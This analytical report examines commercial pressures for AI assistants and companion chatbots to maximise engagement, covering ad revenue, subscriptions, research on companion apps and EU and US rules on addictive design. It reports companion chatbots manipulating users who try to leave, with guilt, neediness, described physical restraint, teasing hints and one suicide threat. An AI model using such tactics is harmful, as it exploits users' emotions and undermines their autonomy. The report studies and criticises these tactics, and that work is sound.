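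OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026. By the end of August, they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and ads were available in 89 countries. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a more visual format with product pictures. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could make advertising harder to distinguish from help.

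Ads still earn little per person. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in August, so $1 billion a year in ad revenue was less than $1 per user, while a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. Many users saw no ads, so revenue per person was higher among those who did, but OpenAI still had far more to gain by turning a free user into a subscriber than by showing that user a few more ads.

Dots are also separate from the advertising for now. The cheapest plan that includes them is ChatGPT Plus (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan*), and PPC Land reports that OpenAI said Plus would carry no ads. This could change. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI promised always to offer a plan without ads but did not rule out extending ads to other paid plans.

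Meta earns most of its money from advertising, but Constantin reports that Muse has no ads. It has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta also promises that its advertising systems won't receive people's conversations with Muse or the data on Muse's cloud computer.

That promise is stricter than Meta's terms for some of its other AI products. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Meta would use conversations with its Meta AI chatbot to choose ads, and that people could avoid this only by not using the chatbot. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reports that Meta's privacy policy lets the company use data people share through the Mac app, including data from business Google accounts, to target ads.

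Constantin points out that the promise about Muse is only a policy, which Meta could change. Meta plans to offer a version later in 2026 that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read the data. But encryption wouldn't remove every link to advertising. If Muse suggests a grocery list based on a recipe someone saved on Instagram, that person may go back to Instagram to look at the recipe and see ads there, and Meta can profit from that visit without reading the conversation.

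A commission on purchases creates pressure on users to buy things rather than to stay. Suppose an assistant's maker receives 3% of whatever its users spend. The maker earns $9 if the assistant finds someone a $300 television, and nothing if it explains how to repair the old one. The maker might lose money if the assistant helps a user get a refund. A maker paid this way could be content with very short conversations, provided they end in a sale.

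*ChatGPT Shows Ads* lists e-commerce as part of OpenAI's strategy for earning money. Meta's announcement describes how Muse can pay for things but doesn't mention whether Meta earns a commission. People can't easily tell whether a shopping suggestion is in their interest unless they know whether the assistant's maker earns money from the sale.

### Does a flat fee remove the pressure?

A subscription might seem to reverse the incentive to encourage use. An assistant's maker pays for the computing power each task uses, while the subscriber pays the same fee however much they use the assistant. On this argument, the maker should want people to use it as little as possible.

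Part of the argument is right. OpenAI says free ChatGPT users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day. That offer makes sense only if messages cost OpenAI money that the ads help to cover.

But subscribers also have to keep paying, and people tend to cancel things they don't use. The table compares two imaginary subscribers to a $20 assistant that costs its maker 30 cents for each day someone uses it:

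| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Days of use a month | 10 | 25 |
| Computing cost a month | $3.00 | $7.50 |
| Left for the maker each month | $17.00 | $12.50 |
| Chance of cancelling each month | 10% | 4% |
| Average length of subscription | 10 months | 25 months |
| Total left for the maker | $170.00 | $312.50 |

The heavy user brings in less each month but nearly twice as much in total. If computing costs more than about 57 cents for each day of use, the light user is more valuable, and at $1 a day the maker loses $5 a month on the heavy user.

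The example also assumes that using an assistant more makes people keep their subscriptions longer. But people may both use the assistant often and keep subscribing because it suits their lives. In that case, pestering light users would raise costs without preventing cancellations. A company would need a randomised experiment to find out which is true of its own users.

Under a flat fee, the most profitable subscriber may be someone who rarely uses the assistant but is convinced it is worth having. Its maker therefore has little reason to prolong conversations but good reason to send regular reminders of what the assistant has done. These reminders are easy to produce, especially if the assistant already monitors the user's apps in the background.

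More expensive plans weaken the argument further. Meta says Muse's subscriptions are for people who want to do more than the free version allows, so a free user who comes to rely on Muse is a likely customer. Someone who outgrows the $20 plan might pay for the $100 one. Heavy use therefore costs Meta money only until it leads people to upgrade.

### Easy to accept, hard to switch off

An assistant can be intrusive even when its maker has little to gain from each interruption. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI* (2026), the technology analyst Chris Selland describes hearing an unfamiliar voice through his earphones at the gym, telling him he was off to a great start. The voice was Workout Buddy, a feature of Apple's fitness software. Selland had apparently agreed to the feature by clicking through a screen while installing an update.

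Turning the voice off was much harder. Selland spent much of the next few workouts searching his iPhone's menus, and asking Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only confused him more. The setting was in the Workout app on his watch, and it applied to only one type of exercise at a time, so silencing the voice for weightlifting didn't silence it on the elliptical trainer.

Separate settings are useful because someone might want encouragement while running but not while lifting weights. The problem is that Selland accepted the feature for every type of workout at once but had to turn it off for each type separately. A single switch for all workouts, with the separate settings under it, would have suited both people who want the feature for some workouts and people who don't want it at all.

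Selland blames the amount technology companies have spent on AI, which he argues puts their product teams under internal pressure to show that people are using it. That may be true of the industry, but Workout Buddy is weak evidence for it. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and Selland himself says its products are usually unobtrusive. A team proud of its new feature could have made the same mistake without pressure to raise engagement. His story is also one person's experience, though it shows how a default setting that someone overlooks during setup can cause weeks of interruptions.

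### Companions that resist a goodbye

The pressure to engage is best documented in companion chatbots, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined what these chatbots do when someone tries to leave. Users often say goodbye first, which gives the software a signal that they are about to go. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was over half among the longest ones.

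The researchers tested six popular apps, holding 200 conversations on each. OpenAI's GPT-4o model played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of them judged whether the reply was manipulative. The table also shows how each app earned money at the time:

| App | Manipulative replies | Ads | Paid extras |
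|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Adding Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, lowered it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, pressing for an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint, as in "*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave*".

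Some of these judgments are debatable, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" But even if none of those replies counted as manipulative, about a quarter of the replies from the first five apps still would.

The results don't support blaming advertising alone. The two worst apps showed ads, but so did Chai, which did better than two apps without ads. Replika and Character.ai depended on subscriptions and other purchases, and more than a quarter of their replies were manipulative. With only six apps, differences in their characters and models could easily matter more than their sources of income.

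The results also don't prove that anyone designed the replies to keep people talking. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover will probably object to a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions or from something nobody intended. Flourish shows that a companion can respond to a goodbye without manipulation. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate of manipulation is unlikely to be above about 1.5%.

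### What the tactics achieve

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each person was then told to say goodbye, and the companion gave a randomly chosen type of reply. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, imagined that they used the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

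| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral reply. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for messages sent after the hint. It is so large partly because people who got a neutral reply sent almost none. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds. If it worked once a day, it would add just over eight hours a year, though people would probably learn to ignore it.

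Curiosity and anger explained part of the increase in engagement, but enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite to the chatbot while trying to leave. A company that measured only engagement would count these exchanges as a success.

The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") is especially attractive to companies because it kept people longest and didn't make them significantly more likely to want to quit. Competition may eventually discourage threats and neediness, which brought strong objections, but it may do little to discourage the hint. However, participants saw the hint only once, and seeing it ten times in a fortnight might annoy them as much as the threats did.

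There are other reasons for caution. The participants were in a paid study and said goodbye because they were instructed to, so they may have been less keen to leave than people who had somewhere to be. The experiments measured how many minutes people stayed, but a company's income depends on whether they return next month. De Freitas and colleagues mention that companion apps have very long sessions but lose many users over time, so longer sessions evidently don't guarantee that people keep using an app.

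A more recent study, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), finds that AI companions behave similarly with real users. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared extracts from their conversations, so the researchers didn't have to rely on memory alone. The companions coaxed people to keep talking, asked to be looked after and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

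The researchers recruited people through online forums and approached some who had already posted about their experiences, so the sample may contain unusually dramatic cases and can't show how common the behaviour is. The study does show that the pressure can continue through a long relationship, which De Freitas's four-message conversations were too short to test.

Companions can also restart a conversation that has ended. In July 2025, *Business Insider* reported on leaked documents about Meta's plans for chatbots that would send unprompted follow-up messages, partly to improve retention. The chatbots would write only to people who had sent them at least five messages in the previous 14 days. They would stop if the first follow-up got no answer, so most uninterested users would get only one unwanted message.

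### What the makers' rules say

The largest AI companies have published rules against this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them not to encourage people to use or rely on Claude more than is in their real interest. It compares the right kind of engagement to visiting a trusted friend, which people do because the friend improves their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

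OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that ignored a goodbye would clearly break that rule. In March, OpenAI also described a section of the previous version as a commitment to optimise ChatGPT's answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

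The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Unprompted suggestions are often difficult cases, because the same message, such as one about Halloween, can help one person and waste another's time.

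凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one by Reuters, says that OpenAI has stated its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec. Outsiders could use De Freitas's method to check whether assistants follow the part about engagement, by saying goodbye to each one a few hundred times and counting the replies that try to prolong the conversation.

That test would still miss part of the problem, because these rules mainly govern how a model behaves. The decision to send a notification may depend on a separate program or a product team's targets. A model could write an honest message that the company then sends to people who don't need it.

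OpenAI's advertising rules include a pledge, quoted by PPC Land, that the company "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that this pledge will be harder to keep than OpenAI's others. Charging for each ad shown gives OpenAI an ongoing reason to want longer conversations, even if nobody tells the model to produce them.

The pledge is also a poor fit for proactive assistants. Someone who used to spend 20 minutes a day sorting email might spend four with an assistant that sends eight alerts, each of which takes half a minute to handle. Time spent falls by 80%, but the person is now interrupted eight times a day. A better pledge would also cover how often people return and whether they are glad they did.

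### From companions to assistants

De Freitas and colleagues excluded general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so their figures don't measure how often Muse, dots or Duet behave this way. The emotional tactics are probably the least likely to carry over to these assistants. Someone who asks for a train ticket has little reason to feel guilty when the conversation ends, and an assistant that begged them to stay would seem broken. People can also judge an assistant by whether it bought the ticket. With a companion, the conversation is the product, so it is harder to tell whether a long one was good or went on too long.

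The hint that there is more to say is the most likely to carry over to AI assistants, because it doesn't need an emotional bond. In another of De Freitas's experiments, with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. An assistant that reads someone's email and calendar nearly always has more to mention, so its hints could be true.

As with other notifications, an assistant's maker gains a visit if the message leaves out the useful part, for example by saying "Something has changed about your trip" instead of "Your flight is 40 minutes late". Assistants could also try to prolong a visit when a task ends, as AI companions do when a user says goodbye, by offering to do something else. Some of those offers will be useful, such as booking a hotel after a flight, so counting offers alone isn't enough to tell whether an assistant is manipulative.

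Companies could test whether their optional messages mainly benefit users or the company by randomly withholding some of them for a few months, as Meta did with Instagram's digests. They would need to compare how often people opened the app, how many useful tasks they completed and how satisfied they were. If people who received fewer messages opened the app less but completed just as many useful tasks and were just as satisfied, the withheld messages had mostly benefited the company.

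## What do the rules on addictive design require?

Several governments now regulate addictive design, which roughly means features that encourage people to use a product compulsively or excessively. These laws are harder to change than a company's own promises about engagement. Lawmakers have mostly had social media feeds in mind, and they usually list notifications as one feature among several. A few US states go further and set hours when certain apps may not send notifications to children.

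### A duty to reduce risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, regulates notifications indirectly. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for serious risks that their design creates, including risks to physical and mental wellbeing, but it doesn't cap the number of notifications an app can send. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that Article 34 requires these platforms to assess such risks diligently, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

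The European Commission, which enforces these duties, therefore doesn't have to prove that a particular alert harmed a particular person. It can penalise a platform for failing to study the effects of its alerts, or for doing too little about a risk it knows of. The platform can choose its own remedy, such as sending fewer alerts or silencing them at night. The drawback is that the law doesn't specify how many alerts are too many.

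Article 28 requires platforms open to minors, including smaller ones, to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). It exempts only the smallest companies. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of non-binding guidelines on how to do this, which recommend turning push notifications off by default for minors.

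### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has accused both TikTok and Meta of breaching the DSA through addictive design. It announced preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 February 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*) and against Meta on 10 July 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*). Preliminary findings are formal accusations that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

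| | TikTok | Instagram and Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Features named | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalised recommendations | The same four |
| Warning signs the company disregarded | Minors' use at night; how often people open the app | Minors' use at night |
| Faults in existing safeguards | Time limits are easy to dismiss; parental controls take time and skill | Much the same, including time limits that are on by default for teenagers |
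| Examples of changes wanted | Disable infinite scroll over time; effective screen-time breaks, including at night; adapt the recommendations | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; effective screen-time breaks; make the recommendations less geared to engagement |

Push notifications are on both lists of features, but the Commission doesn't mention them in its suggested changes. Those changes are only examples, so it could still ask for fewer alerts. Its explanation of the harm is mostly about what feeds do once someone has opened the app. It says a constant supply of new content puts people on "autopilot" and makes them want to keep scrolling. Its complaint that TikTok ignored how often people open the app is the most relevant to notifications, since many alerts exist to get people to open it.

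Neither case appears to have reached a final decision by early December. In *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, an Associated Press report of 6 November, Chan (2026) still calls the February findings preliminary. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, is about scam advertisements and mentions no decision on addictive design.

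If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. A 6% fine on that amount would be about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means. Meta also disagreed, saying that the Commission had not properly considered the company's steps to protect teenagers, according to a news report reposted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission issues preliminary finding* (2026).

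Some lawyers are doubtful too. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable and treats the decision as largely strategic and symbolic. Meta could argue, for instance, that a duty to reduce risks lets the company choose how, so the Commission can't insist that it switch off autoplay. The Commission could answer that Meta has already tried its own methods and they didn't work.

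A later set of accusations against TikTok may matter more for notifications in the long run. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, from 6 November, concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Chan reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to the preferences people state. A company that applied the same principle to its alerts would choose them by what people ask for rather than what they tap.

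### Hours when apps may not alert children

Some American states limit notifications by law. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, covers services that rely heavily on feeds personalised with users' data. Unless a parent consents, these services may not send a child notifications between midnight and 6am, or between 8am and 3pm on weekdays from September to May. In a school week, the ban covers 77 of the 168 hours, or 46%. Until the end of 2026, the limits apply only when the company actually knows that the user is a minor. From January 2027, companies must make a reasonable effort to find out whether a user is a minor.

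New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, is narrower. It prohibits notifications about an addictive feed between midnight and 6am, again unless a parent consents. Without that consent, a 1am notification about a suggested video would be illegal under either law. One about a friend's private message would probably be illegal only under California's, because the message isn't part of the feed. New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the Act takes effect 180 days after the rules become final.

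Utah went further with a law requiring social media companies to turn off, at all hours, push notifications that prompt minors to keep coming back. A federal judge blocked it in September 2024, shortly before it was due to take effect.

California's limits also faced a lawsuit. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, argued that notifications are speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. On 31 December 2024 federal judge Edward Davila blocked the restricted hours for notifications but let most of the law stand. He thought the limits were probably unconstitutional, partly because they left so many other apps free to send alerts. For example, Facebook couldn't send a child notifications at 2am, but a sports site without a personalised feed could still wake the child with a score.

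In September 2025 an appeals court upheld most of what Davila had allowed. NetChoice had appealed only the parts it lost, so the block on the notification hours stayed in place. The block lasts only until a trial or until a court lifts it.

Supporters of these laws can reasonably reply to the free-speech objection that the limits apply regardless of a notification's content and only delay it, since the post is still in the app at 6am. American courts are generally more tolerant of rules about when people may speak than of rules about what they may say. The sports-site problem is harder to answer. A state could treat all apps alike by extending the limits to every one, but that would restrict much more speech and hold back more alerts that families want.

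### Notifications before a jury

Lawsuits over harm to individual users have also challenged notification design. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing a large group of cases against social media companies, allowed many of the claims to continue but not those about how the companies time and cluster notifications. She held that Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for publishing other people's content, protects the companies when an alert concerns another user's post, and that the First Amendment protects alerts that are the company's own messages.

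A state court in Los Angeles held the first of these trials to reach a jury. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her lawyers blamed notifications along with infinite scroll, autoplay and other features. The jury did not decide how much each feature had contributed, so the verdict is poor evidence that notifications in particular harmed her. Both companies said they would appeal.

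### Do the rules cover AI assistants?

The DSA is poorly suited to assistants. It defines an online platform as a service that stores what users post and spreads it to the public, whereas an assistant such as Duet or a dot deals privately with one person. The DSA's strictest duties also apply to very large search engines, so they could cover an assistant that searches the web. But an assistant that repeatedly sends its user unwanted dinner ideas would probably not breach the DSA, however many users it had.

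A law proposed on 11 November would close much of this gap. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which predates the attention economy, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The DSA's ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate people covers only online platforms, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new law's ban would cover every business with an online interface. That would include the makers of Muse, dots and Duet if they sell to consumers in the EU.

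*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that a blacklist of ten deceptive practices includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The second practice could plausibly cover an app that asks every week for permission to send alerts after the user has tapped "Not now". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A misleading alert could therefore break consumer law by keeping someone in an app, even if they never buy anything.

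Article 17 contains the rules on addictive design. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the features it recognises as encouraging compulsive or excessive use include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Digital Fairness Act* that the main obligation is to let people switch off features that their makers designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so. On that wording, an assistant's approval requests probably aren't covered, because the assistant can't do its job without them. A daily stream of ideas meant to bring people back is more likely to be covered, though its maker would probably say it helps users.

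The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default but decided against it, partly because this might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, finds that hard to accept. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred having to opt in. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that annoy everyone and then become an excuse to weaken the law. Her worry fits what happens with notification settings now. An off switch mainly helps people who already know what they want to turn off, and the people Hsu interviewed had plenty of controls but hesitated to use them.

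Companies object that Europe doesn't need another law. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok all told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms. This objection has some merit for the large social networks, as the cases against TikTok and Meta show, but it is less convincing for assistants, which the DSA mostly doesn't cover. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, so companies have little reason to give them up voluntarily.

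The Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year (about €30 per person in the EU), including the value of lost time. It could fine companies up to 6% of their turnover. But the European Parliament and the member states' governments haven't yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the proposal would protect people who use AI agents.

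### Companions and children

A second European proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September, covers chatbots that children use. It and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Under the KIDS Act, AI companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The same duty would apply to general chatbots. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that AI assistants could no longer play the part of human friends to children, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

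Roeingh asks how a company could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. The company could at least measure some of the behaviour that leads to that harm. De Freitas's goodbye test, for example, takes only days, although it would miss an AI companion that starts pressing users to stay only after months.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law might or might not cover a general assistant that remembers its user and chats about their day. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default tell them, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. People harmed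 by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The break reminder is itself an interruption required by law. It is fairly benign because it reaches people who are already on their phones and draws them away from the chatbot, as the Wellspent reminders did with social media. But the interval between reminders is so long that a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot from seven until nine every evening may never see one. A teenager who does see one can probably dismiss it with a tap, a fault the Commission also found in TikTok's time limits.

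SB 243 does not limit how often a companion starts a conversation. An early draft would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, the feature behind the comparison with slot machines, but legislators removed the ban before passing the bill. A companion could therefore comply with the reminder rule all evening and still send the same teenager a message at midnight saying it misses them. SB 976 might not stop that message either, even if the courts allowed its limits on notification hours, because it covers services with personalised feeds, which many companion apps don't have.

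### Weak evidence and missed messages

Research gives these laws limited support. In Dekker's trial, a week without notifications changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they used them. None of the notification trials tested night-time limits on teenagers, the group these laws are mostly about. If alerts prompt only a small share of phone use, limiting them may do little to reduce compulsive use, and regulators who focus on alerts could fail to address the feed.

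However, a law doesn't need as much proof as a medicine. Limits on alerts at night impose little burden, and a sound at 2am can wake a child whether or not it leads to more scrolling. The case for limits during school hours is somewhat weaker, since a school that makes pupils put their phones away has already dealt with most of the problem. States could also improve the evidence by introducing limits in some districts before others and comparing children's sleep, though none of these laws provides for that.

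The other drawback is that people lose useful alerts. Silencing all notifications made people in two trials more afraid of missing out, and a teenager whose friends arrange everything on Instagram could miss a change of plan during the school day. But these laws are closer to batching notifications than to silencing them. California's would let an app hold its alerts and deliver them at 3pm, so children would know when to expect them. Delivery at known times worked best in the Indian trial. Calls and ordinary text messages would still get through, and parents could consent to the rest.

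New York's approach restricts fewer useful alerts because it covers only those about the feed. It also gives companies a reason to make feed alerts look like other alerts, for example by presenting a recommended video as a message from a friend who liked it.
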